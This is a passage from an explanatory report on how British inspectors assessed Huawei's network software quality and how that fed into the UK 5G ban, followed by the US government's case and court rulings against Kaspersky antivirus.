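Not all of these roughly 1,200 unsafe calls are vulnerabilities. An unsafe call does no harm if the programmer has already checked the length of the data, or if an attacker cannot influence the data. But a single forgotten check could let an attacker in, and no inspector has time to review every call by hand.

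The most troubling discovery was that some of the functions with safe names were not safe. C allows a programmer to define an abbreviation, which the computer replaces with something else before compiling the program. HCSEC found definitions of this form:

`#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)`

A programmer who used the function on the left would supply the size of the destination, `destMax`, and expect the computer to check it. The definition ignores that number and calls the ordinary unsafe function. Another definition did call a safe function, but it gave the amount of data to be copied as the size of the destination. The check then compared that amount with itself, so it could never fail. A call of this second kind would probably have counted as safe in the table, so the percentages may be too low.

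Definitions like these make the source code much harder to inspect, because the reader sees the name of a safe function where the code calls an unsafe one. They would also defeat a simple search for forbidden functions, which may be why developers wrote them. The Board suspected that some developers were "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". HCSEC also found that Huawei's programmers had wrongly switched off warnings from automatic error-checking tools.

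These figures can't show whether Huawei was worse than its rivals without similar tests on other suppliers' products. John Gilmore, a programmer who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote on a cryptography mailing list that HCSEC was finding "typical industry-wide security issues" (Gilmore, 2020, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*). He may have been right about many of the individual flaws. But some of the criticism doesn't depend on a comparison with rivals, because Huawei was breaking its own compulsory rules five years after introducing them, in a version that was supposed to demonstrate its progress.

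In September 2018 the Board gave Huawei until October to write a credible plan for repairing this one product. Most of the document Huawei submitted was a general security analysis, based largely on American government guidance. It dealt more with how Huawei's processes were supposed to work than with what HCSEC had found in the software. Huawei had another four weeks to improve the plan but made no substantive progress.

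HCSEC tested the base station again in 2019, along with a broadband product. Huawei had corrected most of the specific faults found in the earlier analyses and improved on some measures, but its programmers were still breaking the coding rules.

### The outdated operating system

The critical software that the NCSC asked about in Shenzhen in 2017 was an operating system that Huawei had bought from another company and used on a very large number of circuit boards in British networks. Its maker was going to end normal support in 2020, after which new flaws might go uncorrected, but Huawei expected many of the products to stay in use longer. Huawei was responsible for making sure the software was supported for as long as the products were in use, but the NCSC noticed the problem before Huawei did.

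The operating system's age also made every other flaw more dangerous. A modern operating system gives each program its own area of memory and stops it from accessing the others, so an attacker who takes over one program still has to break into the next. In Huawei's old system, all programs shared a single memory space, so an overflow in any program was enough to compromise them all. Huawei paid the system's maker for extended support, which would help with newly discovered flaws but could not change this design.

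Replacing it was risky too. Huawei offered its own system, based on the free operating system Linux, which did separate programs from each other. But engineers would have to adapt old programs that had always shared memory and replace some boards that were too weak to run the new system. The NCSC was also unsure whether Huawei could maintain the system, and concluded in 2019 that the company's plans for doing so "were not practically sustainable".

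Work in the networks did not begin until 18 months after the NCSC's discovery. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019. By then, American trade sanctions had probably made it harder for Huawei to get support for the old system. Huawei and the operators dealt with another 35% during 2020, even though engineers often had to travel to the equipment during the pandemic. The Oversight Board called this "remarkable".

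By the start of 2021, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 52% of the boards. Another 23% had reached the end of their supported life, and the Board did not specify whether operators had removed these from their networks. That left 25% for them to deal with. The Board expected the work planned for 2021 to reduce the risk to a manageable level.

### The critical flaws of 2019

In 2019 HCSEC found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed-access products, which connect the lines from homes and offices to the rest of the network. The flaws were in the code that interprets messages from the customer's side, so an attacker might not have needed to get past the operator's other defences. The HCSEC Oversight Board blamed particularly poor programming, made worse by the old operating system. Operators had to take "extraordinary action" to protect themselves. As far as the NCSC knew,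 nobody had exploited the flaws in Britain.

Huawei fixed the flaws on time, but in doing so its engineers added a command that could switch off a whole layer of the product's other protections. The NCSC thought this showed "a complete lack of security awareness". It had also demanded that Huawei completely rewrite the faulty code and redesign the product's security. By the 2020 report, Huawei had changed much of the code but had not finished the work. A year later the Board reported that all the vulnerabilities were gone and that HCSEC had re-examined the rewritten code.

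This was awkward for Huawei because the product had already gone through its improvement programme. It also shows why the NCSC cared so much about engineering processes. A supplier can fix every flaw inspectors report and still introduce new ones just as fast, sometimes in the fixes themselves.

For a time that year, HCSEC withheld from Huawei the full details of a flaw of "national significance". This may have been the fixed-access problem, since both were exceptionally serious and the NCSC said it had directed Huawei's repairs in one case in 2019. But the Board never connected the delay with the fixed-access products.

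### Did China put the flaws there?

The NCSC said in 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference". It attributed them to poor engineering and poor security habits, and said many different attackers could exploit them.

It did not publish its reasoning, but the evidence fits this explanation fairly well. HCSEC found elementary faults in many products, and these would often have helped China's rivals as much as China. An intelligence agency that wanted its own way into British networks would have little reason to leave in OpenSSL flaws that anybody could read about. Huawei's disorganized build systems must also have made work harder for its own engineers.

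The false "safe" functions are the hardest finding to explain as carelessness, because somebody had to write them on purpose. But a programmer could have had an obvious motive, which was to get old code through an inspection without rewriting it.

The statement covers only the defects HCSEC had identified, so it does not rule out a well-hidden back door in code that nobody had examined. Poorly written code makes a back door easier to hide. The Chinese state could also exploit flaws it had not created. The Board's 2021 report did not repeat the statement, but its technical section was much shorter, and nothing in the report suggested that the NCSC had changed its mind.

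### Huawei's reply and its $2 billion programme

Huawei had rejected HCSEC's report in 2016, but it did not publicly contest these findings in the same way. A spokesman told Computer Weekly in 2018 that the company was grateful for the feedback and committed to dealing with the problems. Later that year, after the plan for the base station failed, the NCSC wrote to Huawei and again asked for a credible programme of repairs and wider reform. Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to change how it developed software throughout the company.

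The NCSC welcomed the money but considered it "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". Its technical director thought the work would take about five years at best. The Board noted that Huawei had made similarly strong commitments in a 2012 policy paper and repeated them since, without any visible improvement. It wanted to see better code in several versions of several products, because Huawei might put extra effort into a single version that it knew HCSEC would inspect.

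The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2020 that the NCSC had still not seen a credible plan or a reasonable breakdown of the $2 billion. Huawei's 5G products were slightly better than its 4G ones, but the NCSC suspected that the company was fixing particular faults in products sold to Britain instead of changing how it worked everywhere. The Board had no authority over Huawei's worldwide operations, so it could judge the programme only by what reached HCSEC in Banbury. In 2021 the Board listed the programme among the subjects of previous years and did not assess it separately.

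Huawei was happier with the 2021 report. In a statement quoted in Total Telecom's *The good the bad and the unclear*, it pointed to the Board's praise for its "sustained progress" and for the work on the old operating system. The praise applied to the repair of known faults, and the Board had found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year. Huawei also described itself as the only vendor to operate under a centre like HCSEC.

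## Did the technical findings decide what Britain did about Huawei?

HCSEC's findings gave Britain good reasons to restrict Huawei, but they did not by themselves lead to the ban. The Oversight Board had offered only limited assurance since July 2018, yet in January 2020 ministers allowed Huawei to supply part of the country's 5G networks. They reversed that decision in July, two months after a new American rule threatened Huawei's supply of chips. The findings mattered then because what the NCSC had seen of Huawei's engineering made it unwilling to trust the company to redesign its products safely.

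### No technical grounds for a total ban

On 10 July 2019, while the government was reviewing the security of telecoms suppliers, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, gave its opinion on Huawei. Its chairman, Norman Lamb, wrote to the culture secretary, Jeremy Wright, that there were no technical grounds for excluding Huawei entirely from British telecoms networks. Parliament's records list the letter under the committee's present name, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Letter from the Chair to the Secretary of State* (2019).

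His reasons, given in Computer Weekly's *No technical grounds to ban Huawei, DCMS told*, concerned networks and markets more than the quality of Huawei's code. Engineers design telecoms networks to stay secure even if individual parts are not. Other suppliers also use equipment made in China, so a ban on Huawei would not remove all possible Chinese influence. With one fewer supplier, operators would find it harder to demand good security from the rest.

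The point about Chinese factories is fairly weak, because a European company that assembles its equipment in China still writes its own software updates. The argument about network design is better, although good design might not have stopped an attacker from exploiting the critical fixed-access flaws HCSEC found that year.

Lamb urged the government to follow HCSEC's work closely and to be ready to restrict Huawei's equipment if the company's progress remained unsatisfactory. He limited his conclusion to technical matters. TechRadar quoted him as saying there might "well be geopolitical or ethical grounds" for a ban.

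The Intelligence and Security Committee discussed the geopolitical side in the same month. It was concerned about trust between the members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The committee stressed that Huawei would not endanger the channels the allies use to exchange intelligence, because these would always be separate. "It is about perception as much as anything", it wrote. It also mentioned the suspicion that Britain's wish for a strong economic relationship with China was influencing its judgement. Parliamentarians were therefore openly discussing political motives for both keeping and excluding Huawei a year before the ban.

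Wright presented the review's conclusions on 22 July. According to UK Parliament's *Government statement on telecoms supply chain review* (2019), he told MPs that the industry's existing protections were unlikely to be adequate and proposed a new security framework for telecoms.

### January 2020: a limited role

On 28 January 2020 the government announced that operators could not use high-risk vendors in the core of the network, which manages customers' connections and directs their traffic, or in sensitive places such as nuclear sites and military bases. Fortune (2020) reported that Huawei could supply up to 35% of the radio equipment that connects phones to the network, and that it already had a similar share of Britain's 4G networks. The cap would therefore do little to reduce Huawei's overall share, although BT and Vodafone might have trouble getting below it.

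The United States had wanted an outright ban. By then HCSEC's detailed findings on the 4G base station had been public for ten months, and neither those findings nor American lobbying had persuaded ministers to exclude Huawei. The NCSC still believed it could manage the risk from Huawei's equipment at the edge of the network.

The January policy also allowed operators to use a high-risk vendor's equipment only if the NCSC had designed and was supervising a specific plan to manage the risks from that vendor. Huawei was the only company with such a plan, and the plan depended on HCSEC. If HCSEC could no longer examine Huawei's new products properly, British operators would have to stop buying them, even if nobody had found new problems with them.

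### The American chip rule

The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019. Companies then needed an American licence to sell controlled American technology to Huawei. Foreign products also needed a licence if American technology made up more than a certain share of them, usually 25%.

The controls did less damage to Huawei than they might have done, according to the analysis the NCSC published to explain the July decision. Huawei concluded that many of the parts it relied on were not subject to the controls, and it had stockpiled others. It also replaced many American components with ones designed by its subsidiary, HiSilicon. HCSEC had begun to examine the modified products by December 2019, and the NCSC initially thought it and HCSEC could cope with the changes.

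On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department announced a rule restricting the replacements, which it presented as a response to Huawei's "efforts to undermine" the Entity List (WilmerHale, 2020). Under the rule, a factory anywhere needed an American licence to supply Huawei with a chip that Huawei had helped to design, if the factory used manufacturing equipment based on controlled American technology. The amount of American technology in the chip itself no longer mattered. Chip-makers almost everywhere used American tools, so the NCSC saw no way for a supplier to keep making HiSilicon's processors legally without a licence. It did not expect the US government to grant licences for the most important products.

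The NCSC then considered what might happen next. Huawei could ignore the rule, but it had promised not to, and the British government would not have accepted equipment supplied illegally. The US government could relax the rule, but that seemed unlikely. Otherwise Huawei would have to redesign its products to use either ordinary processors bought from other companies or new chips made with almost no American technology.

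Engineers normally choose the processor at the start of a design and build the rest of the product around it, so switching to ordinary processors later can be a major job. The NCSC called it "fraught with risk". HCSEC's work had its clearest influence on this part of the decision. The NCSC wrote that Huawei's record in software engineering gave it no confidence that the company could make the change and keep its products secure and reliable. It might have trusted a supplier with a better record to do so.

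The NCSC thought that making advanced chips without American technology would normally take decades. If Huawei or its partners did it quickly, they would be using new and untested tools under extreme time pressure. HCSEC, which already struggled to recruit, would have to study these tools as well as the products. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the redesigned equipment would be extremely hard, and perhaps impossible.

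A redesign was less urgent if Huawei had large stockpiles of chips, but the NCSC did not know how many it had. Huawei had offered to set aside enough existing equipment to supply two British operators for five years. Victor Zhang, a Huawei vice-president, told MPs in evidence published by UK Parliament that it would take a long time to work out the rule's effects. The NCSC also said it was too early to know exactly when the rule would disrupt supplies, but estimated three to twelve months. It decided not to wait because operators were making long-term plans and signing contracts based on its January advice.

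Part of this assessment was a forecast of American policy. The NCSC thought it highly likely that, if Huawei found a way round the rule, Washington would keep changing it until it worked. This political judgement was a reasonable reading of the previous year's events, but HCSEC's laboratory work could not confirm or refute it.

### Where ministers went beyond the published advice

The government announced its new policy on 14 July 2020. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, operators could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and had to remove what they had from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers went further than the NCSC's published analysis on some points.

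| Equipment | NCSC's published advice | Government's 5G decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5G equipment redesigned because of the American rule | Do not use it | No purchases after 2020 |
| 5G equipment of the earlier design | Still covered by the plan for managing Huawei's risks | No purchases after 2020; removal by the end of 2027 |
| New equipment for fibre broadband | Allow it for a short transitional period, after consulting operators | Outside the 5G ban |
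| All Huawei equipment in fixed and mobile networks | Removing it would be riskier than keeping it | No general removal |

The published technical case supports the ban on new purchases much better than it supports the 2027 removal deadline. The NCSC's analysis does not mention 2027 or recommend removing the 5G equipment that operators had already installed, though the NCSC may have given ministers further advice in private. However, a withdrawal over seven years is much less disruptive than the rapid replacement of Huawei equipment across all networks, which the NCSC called "perilous". Operators would also have needed another supplier eventually, once they could no longer buy approved Huawei equipment.

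Britain followed the NCSC's advice more closely on fibre broadband. The same American rule affected Huawei's fibre equipment, and the NCSC wrote that in almost any other circumstances it would have recommended excluding that equipment too. But Nokia was the only other large supplier, and the NCSC thought that depending on one company would be more dangerous than continuing with Huawei for a while. Mobile operators could still choose between Nokia and Ericsson. Britain treated Huawei's mobile and fibre equipment differently because of the number of competing suppliers, not because HCSEC had found one kind to be safer than the other.

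The HCSEC Oversight Board said in the foreword to its 2020 report that it "has had no input into" Britain's decisions about Huawei. Its reports could still have influenced ministers, because the NCSC's analysis cited them as evidence of Huawei's quality problems. But the Board did not recommend a ban, and in the 2020 report the NCSC still described the existing arrangements, including HCSEC, as the best way to manage the risk of Huawei's involvement.

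### Did Britain give in to American pressure?

Donald Trump, then the American president, said on the day of the announcement that he had persuaded countries such as Britain to block Huawei. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, denied it the next morning. *UK denies Trump influenced decision to ban China’s Huawei from 5G networks* (Browne, 2020) quotes him as saying that "all sorts of people" could try to claim credit, but that the decision was based on the NCSC's technical assessment. The government repeated this position in December, expressing "complete confidence" in its experts' independent assessment in the *Government Response to the Committee’s Second Report of Session 2019–21* (UK Government, 2020).

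A few days after the ban, the Observer newspaper reported that British officials had told Huawei something different in private. In the version reprinted by the Taipei Times (2020), they said geopolitics had played a part, and gave Huawei the impression that Britain might reconsider if Trump lost the coming election and Washington softened its policy. The story is plausible, but it is not strong evidence on its own. Bloomberg pointed out that the Observer did not say how it knew this, and the officials had a motive to blame Washington, which might have made Huawei less angry at the British government.

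In January 2022, Vince Cable said that Britain banned Huawei "because the Americans told us we should do it" and that national security had nothing to do with it, according to The Express Tribune's *UK banned Huawei because of 'US pressure': former minister* (2022), which took his remarks from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Cable was business secretary from 2010 to 2015 and had left government before ministers made the decision. He also said that the intelligence services had repeatedly assured him there was no risk in using Huawei. That is hard to reconcile with GCHQ's supervision of HCSEC during those years, which took place because officials thought there might be a risk.

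Oliver Dowden, who announced the ban as digital secretary, was in a much better position to know. In September 2023 he told MPs that he had personally taken the decision, and presented it as an example of the government's robust response to threats from China (*Security Update Debate*, 2023, republished by the website Parallel Parliament). His answer did not mention chips or American sanctions. This doesn't necessarily contradict what the government said in 2020, since Britain had classed Huawei as a high-risk vendor partly because of the Chinese state. But it suggests that he saw the ban as more than a response to a supply problem.

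The order of events is better evidence than any of these recollections. In January, Britain refused the ban that Washington wanted. It changed its policy only after the American rule had altered the products Huawei could make, and even then it left fibre broadband out of the ban. Simple obedience to Washington does not explain this well. But American policy had created the technical problem that the NCSC assessed. The United States could make Huawei's future equipment too difficult to assess, so it did not need to convince Britain that the existing equipment was unsafe.

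Direct political pressure may still have affected the details, especially the removal deadline. Pressure also came from Parliament's Defence Committee, which in October 2020 alleged that Huawei was colluding with the Chinese state and suggested bringing the deadline forward to 2025. City AM's *Huawei* noted that the committee relied on testimony from academics and security experts and offered no new evidence. Huawei dismissed the committee's report as opinion.

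### How the sanctions hampered the inspectors

The United States had added Huawei's British subsidiary to its Entity List. HCSEC, which inspected Huawei for the British state, was part of that subsidiary, so suppliers of controlled American technology had to treat the laboratory like the rest of the company. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that this impeded or delayed some purchases and transfers of testing tools and equipment in 2019. The laboratory still completed its programme that year, but the Board said HCSEC needed a more lasting solution.

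The May 2020 rule was potentially much worse. The NCSC understood it to prevent Huawei from sending affected products to HCSEC, along with designs and binaries that the inspectors needed. On that reading, Washington would have stopped Britain from checking such equipment for flaws, even though it considered Huawei a security threat.

The NCSC and Huawei agreed to move HCSEC into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the Entity List. The transfer took place on 1 November 2020, and the HCSEC Oversight Board described it as the only way to keep the centre running. The company's Companies House entry shows that it was set up on 10 January, four months before the new rule, so the original blacklisting had probably prompted the planning.

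The move solved the legal problem of getting products to Banbury, but it did not lead the government to reconsider the ban. The NCSC had already written in July that the redesigned products would be too hard to assess, even with HCSEC working normally.

### The 2021 Act and the 2022 direction

The 2020 decisions were at first policy and advice, and the government needed a new law to enforce them. Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in November 2021. The Act placed stronger security duties on all telecoms operators, whatever equipment they used. It also allowed ministers to designate a supplier on national security grounds and to direct operators to limit or stop their use of its products, or to remove them.

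The general duties deal with poor security wherever it occurs, and the NCSC expected them to improve every vendor's equipment. The power to designate a supplier, by contrast, lets ministers act on other concerns, such as the laws of the supplier's home country, without first finding a flaw in its products.

Parallel Parliament's *Telecommunications (Security) Bill* records a minister telling Parliament during the bill's passage that the government would normally publish its directions but could withhold them in rare cases to protect national security. Ministers had already published drafts of the documents for Huawei in November 2020.

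The government's final direction, issued in October 2022, made the 2027 deadline legally binding. It also gave operators until the end of 2023, instead of January 2023, to remove Huawei from the core of their networks. Lord Alton complained about the delay in a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *China* (2022). He quoted the government's warning that "covert and malicious functionality could be embedded in Huawei's equipment".

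This warning was about sabotage, whereas the NCSC's published case in July 2020 had mostly been about redesigned products and the difficulty of checking them. The two concerns are compatible, since a back door is easier to hide in equipment that inspectors cannot assess properly. But the warning was only about what "could" happen. The NCSC had attributed the defects HCSEC found to bad engineering, not Chinese state interference, and the warning included no claim that anyone had since found a back door.

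As of December 2026, operators have about a year left to finish removing Huawei from their 5G networks, with the House of Lords Library giving the deadline as the end of 2027. Company accounts give a rough idea of Huawei's decline in Britain. According to Endole, a business information service, turnover at its main British company fell by 18% in 2024 to £188 million, and its staff by 32% to 176. These figures cover more than 5G, however, and don't measure how much Huawei equipment is still running in British networks.

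### The end of the annual reports

The June 2021 report appears to have been the last that the Oversight Board published, though nothing in it suggested that the series was ending. The Board promised to continue its supervision and had extended the auditors' contract to 2022. However, it expected operators to submit far fewer new products to HCSEC after the ban, which would have left less to report.

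Around June 2023, the Telegraph reported that Nadine Dorries, culture secretary from September 2021 to September 2022, had decided to shelve the next report. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeated the claim. Huawei declined to comment, and the department responsible did not immediately reply. The timing fits, because Dorries was in office when a report on 2021 would have been due. But the Board's terms of reference left the distribution of its reports to the National Security Adviser, not the culture secretary. The claim seems to rest on the Telegraph's story alone and includes no clear reason for the decision.

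CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, which draws on official filings, lists the company that holds HCSEC as active at an address in Banbury. The company filed full accounts for 2024 and a routine confirmation of its details in December 2025. City AM reported in 2023 that HCSEC's work was continuing in Banbury. The later filings make it likely that the centre is still operating, but they do not show how many products it now examines or what it has found since 2020.

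## What evidence did the United States offer against Kaspersky?

American officials argued publicly that an antivirus program has almost unlimited access to the computers it protects, and that Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the country's intelligence services. They concluded that Russia could spy through the software even if the company did not want it to. The government has good support for its claims about access and Russian law. However, officials did not describe any laboratory test of the software in their public case, and the government has not published proof that Russia ever used it to spy.

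The United States acted in three stages, each broader than the last.

| Action | Who had to comply | What it covered | Legal condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security directive, September 2017 | Federal agencies, except for national security systems and some military and intelligence ones | Kaspersky-branded products | A "known or reasonably suspected" risk |
| Section 1634 of the defence authorisation act, December 2017 | The whole federal government, from October 2018 | All Kaspersky hardware, software and services, including code inside other products | None, beyond the limits in the Constitution |
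| Commerce Department ban, June 2024 | Kaspersky and its American resellers | Antivirus and cyber security products for anyone in the United States | An "undue or unacceptable" risk |

### The directive of 2017

Some Americans had suspected Kaspersky for years, but Congress began to examine the company seriously only after Russian intelligence interfered in the 2016 presidential election. In May 2017 the heads of six intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), told a Senate committee that they would not use the company's software. In July the government's purchasing agency removed Kaspersky from its lists of approved suppliers. The Department of Homeland Security's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Application for a Preliminary Injunction* (2018), which government lawyers filed after Kaspersky sued, recounts these events. The intelligence chiefs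 may well have had good secret reasons for their answers, but they gave no evidence that outsiders could check.

On 13 September Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, ordered federal agencies to find any Kaspersky products on their systems within 30 days, to plan their removal within 60 and, unless she told them otherwise, to start removing them after 90. The order, *BOD 17-01*, is available from CISA, Homeland Security's cyber security agency. It lists the products but contains no evidence. It excludes Kaspersky's threat reports and training courses, which suggests that Duke was worried about software running on government computers rather than all dealings with the company.

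Kaspersky sent its objections in November and met officials on the 29th. A week later Duke confirmed the order unchanged. Kaspersky's lawyers called the process an illusion, because Duke had labelled its products a threat before hearing from the company and some agencies had already begun to remove them. The government replied that those agencies had acted on their own initiative. Kaspersky was able to argue about the risk, but the procedure did not include an examination of its products.

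### The argument, step by step

Duke's first concern was the deep access that all antivirus software needs. The department's lawyers pointed out that Russian agents could use that access to disguise malicious code as an update, withhold an update that a computer needed, or copy almost any file on the pretext of checking it for viruses.

Under their licence agreement, customers also let Kaspersky's software send some data to servers in Russia or accessible from there. They sent much more if they joined the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN), which collects information about suspicious files from users' computers.

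The department next turned to Russian law, relying partly on an opinion by Peter Maggs, an expert on the subject. It argued that Russian companies must assist the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, and give it access to users' data. They must also install equipment that lets the FSB monitor traffic between them and their customers. *Report of Prof Dr Kaj Hober* interprets the law on the FSB as also covering foreign companies active in Russia. If that is right, many Western firms had similar duties, though a company with only a sales office in Moscow has less to hand over than one that writes its software there.

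The department concluded from these steps that Russia could exploit Kaspersky's access "with or without the company's cooperation", which makes this almost entirely a jurisdiction risk.

The department also argued that Kaspersky had an unusually close relationship with the FSB. It cited public reports that the two had worked together on a software project, and said their technicians worked side by side on FSB investigations. It pointed to the backgrounds of senior executives as well. Eugene Kaspersky, the founder and chief executive, had studied at an engineering school overseen by the KGB and then worked for the defence ministry. The chief operating officer was a former lieutenant-colonel, and the company's top lawyer had served in the KGB.

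Kaspersky's *Reply Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Application for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) treats these alleged ties as the most critical part of the case and objects that only uncorroborated news reports supported them. The government's lawyers answered that the company had not identified any inaccurate reports. Kaspersky said it had already responded in detail in its submission to the department, and did not go through the allegations again in court. The disagreement matters less than Kaspersky suggested because the argument from Russian law does not depend on such ties, though close ties would make the company more likely to help Russian intelligence willingly.

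### What the record contained

The public record behind the directive ran to several hundred pages. Jeanette Manfra, the department's assistant secretary for cybersecurity, set out the evidence in two memoranda, the first of which was 21 pages long and had 47 exhibits. The record also included Maggs's opinion and two risk assessments, totalling about 19 pages, from the department's cyber security centre.

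The risk assessments were the closest thing to a technical evaluation. The government's lawyers cited the first one for the kinds of data that KSN collects and for how an attacker might misuse updates, both of which concern what the software could do by design. The lawyers' description of the record did not mention any test in which engineers had inspected Kaspersky's code or watched what it sent to Moscow. Kaspersky objected that a centre inside the department could not provide an independent assessment, and said the rest of the record consisted almost entirely of news reports. The claim about news reports was exaggerated, given the legal opinion, but the company was right that very little of the evidence came from examining its products.

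A classified annex may have contained stronger evidence. Duke said the unclassified evidence alone justified her decision. The department reserved the right to rely on the annex if the judge disagreed, but the case ended before it needed to. Kaspersky's lawyers complained, with some justification, that the government was hinting at secret proof while saying it did not need any.

In its second lawsuit, against the act of Congress, Kaspersky pointed out that Homeland Security officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. The department answered this kind of objection by saying that it didn't have to show a breach. Its lawyers wrote that the law on federal information security exists to prevent intrusions and requires "only the possibility of danger". Taken literally, that standard would cover almost any antivirus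 company, since any of them could in theory misuse its access. The department's actual argument was more demanding, because it also depended on Russia's laws and Russia's record of cyber attacks.

Kaspersky also argued that nothing urgent had happened in 2017. A Wired article had made many of the same allegations in 2012, and the company said the main change since then was political pressure after the 2016 election. This argument is partly fair, but Russia's interference in the election was also relevant evidence, because the danger depended on what Russia was willing to do as well as on what the software made possible.

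### The NSA files

In October 2017, a few weeks after the directive, the Wall Street Journal published a story that, if true, supplied the missing example. An NSA contractor had reportedly taken highly classified material home and put it on his own computer, where Kaspersky's software detected the files. Russian hackers then reportedly targeted the machine and stole a large amount of data, including details of how the United States breaks into foreign networks. The newspaper said the theft happened in 2015 and was not discovered until the spring of 2016.

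Kaspersky searched its records for the incident, using non-Russian analysts based outside Russia, and gave its account in *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. At the time of the incident, the company was looking for software used by the Equation Group, a very sophisticated team of hackers. Kaspersky exposed the group publicly in 2015, and many believe it is the NSA or another state body, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group*.

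The company's account, in order, is this:

1. From 11 September 2014, Kaspersky's software on a computer in or near Baltimore raised repeated alarms about Equation files. The user had a home version of the product, with KSN and the automatic submission of new malware switched on, as Kaspersky's *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incident* describes.
2. One of the suspicious files was an archive, a single compressed file that holds many others. The software uploaded all of it.
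3. An analyst opened the archive and found what appeared to be the source code of Equation hacking tools, together with four Word documents that bore classification markings.
4. The analyst told the chief executive, who ordered the archive's deletion. Kaspersky kept only the malicious programs that its software had recognised.

Kaspersky also suggested how somebody else might have stolen the files. On 4 October the user installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office containing a program that gave outsiders access to the computer. The company inferred that the user had switched off the antivirus to run it. Over two months the antivirus raised 121 other alerts on the same machine, so several intruders may have had access. The servers controlling the malware were registered to somebody apparently in China, though its author was allegedly a Russian who had sold it on criminal forums.

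In both accounts, someone kept secret American material on a home computer and Kaspersky's software detected some of it. Kaspersky's dates are earlier than the newspaper's, but the company thought it had found the source of the story. The accounts differ on the most important point, whether Russian hackers learned of the files through Kaspersky.

Kaspersky said it had found no indication that the information left its own network. This is fairly weak reassurance, because the company was investigating itself and had deleted the archive. It also acknowledged in *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incident* (2017) that intruders known as Duqu 2.0 had been in its systems at around the time of the alleged theft, so somebody else might have read its analysts' files even if the analysts behaved properly. Kaspersky offered to provide all its data on the incident for an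 independent audit. An auditor could have checked much of the company's account of what the software uploaded, but would have had more trouble proving that nobody in Moscow had passed on a copy.

The public evidence does not establish that Russian intelligence obtained the files through Kaspersky. Duke's three stated concerns did not include the incident, which the press had not yet reported, and the Commerce Department did not mention it in its published reasons in 2024. But even Kaspersky's version of the incident is good evidence for the first part of the government's argument, because an ordinary home product with a common setting switched on sent documents marked as classified to a Russian company without anyone needing to intend it.

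### Why the courts upheld the ban

By the time Duke confirmed her directive, Congress had passed a broader ban. Senator Jeanne Shaheen had proposed a version of it in July. The ban became section 1634 of the defence authorisation act, which President Trump signed in mid-December. It prohibited every part of the federal government from using anything that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part".

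Kaspersky sued over both the directive and the act. It argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person or group without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws. Kollar-Kotelly (2018) dismissed both lawsuits in May 2018 in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. et al v. Department of Homeland Security et al*. Three appeal judges upheld her decision that November, and Tatel (2018) gave their reasons in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*.

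The government conceded that section 1634 singled out Kaspersky, so the court had to decide whether the ban was a punishment. Courts consider whether a law resembles punishments that legislatures imposed in the past, whether it reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress showed an intention to punish. The second question usually matters most. A law can be harsher than necessary and still pass this test, but it fails if the burden is so far out of proportion to the stated purpose that a court can no longer believe that purpose is the real one.

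Tatel readily accepted that Congress wanted to protect federal computers. It had heard experts warn that Russia could use Kaspersky's products to get into them, and it responded by removing the products. He compared the ban to "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". Kaspersky lost one important customer but remained free to sell to everyone else.

Kaspersky proposed several milder measures, such as giving the ban an expiry date or permitting the software if the company stopped operating in Russia. It also suggested that Congress could have relied on debarment, the normal procedure for excluding a supplier from government contracts. Tatel replied that debarment would block new contracts without removing software that agencies had already installed. He added that an expiry date would protect the agencies' computers less well, and that making Kaspersky leave Russia would replace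 one burden with another.

The company also asked why Congress had not passed a general law covering every cyber security firm that did business in Russia, had servers there or gave information to Russian intelligence agencies. This was one of Kaspersky's better arguments, since the government's concern about Russian law applied to other companies too. Tatel answered that the experts had warned about Kaspersky, and that Congress could deal with the most urgent threat first. He noted that section 1634 also ordered a wider review of how the government removes suspect products.

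The other questions did little to help Kaspersky. The historical cases mostly concerned people whom legislatures had barred from their professions for disloyalty, and Tatel thought a company does not suffer disgrace as a person does. Kaspersky's only evidence of a wish to punish it was a few public remarks by Shaheen about protecting government systems.

The judges did not need proof that Kaspersky's software was dangerous. The case ended at such an early stage that they had to accept the factual claims in the company's complaint. They used the congressional hearings only to show what Congress had been told, and Tatel stated that they were not relying on its truth. He also wrote that the ban would pass even if the government's aims had to be "clear and convincing", but that standard applied to Congress's purpose, not to the facts about the software. Tatel referred to a "not insignificant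 probability" that the products could have compromised federal systems, but he did not try to estimate it.

This is a sensible rule for a legislature deciding what its own government should use, because agencies would otherwise have to wait for a break-in before changing their antivirus software. But it also means that the ruling is not an independent finding against Kaspersky.

In its lawsuit over the directive, Kaspersky argued that Homeland Security had acted without an adequate factual basis. The judges dismissed the case for a procedural reason, without deciding whether the department's evidence was good enough. Section 1634 already prohibited everything that the directive did, so cancelling the directive alone would not have helped the company.

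### The ban of 2024

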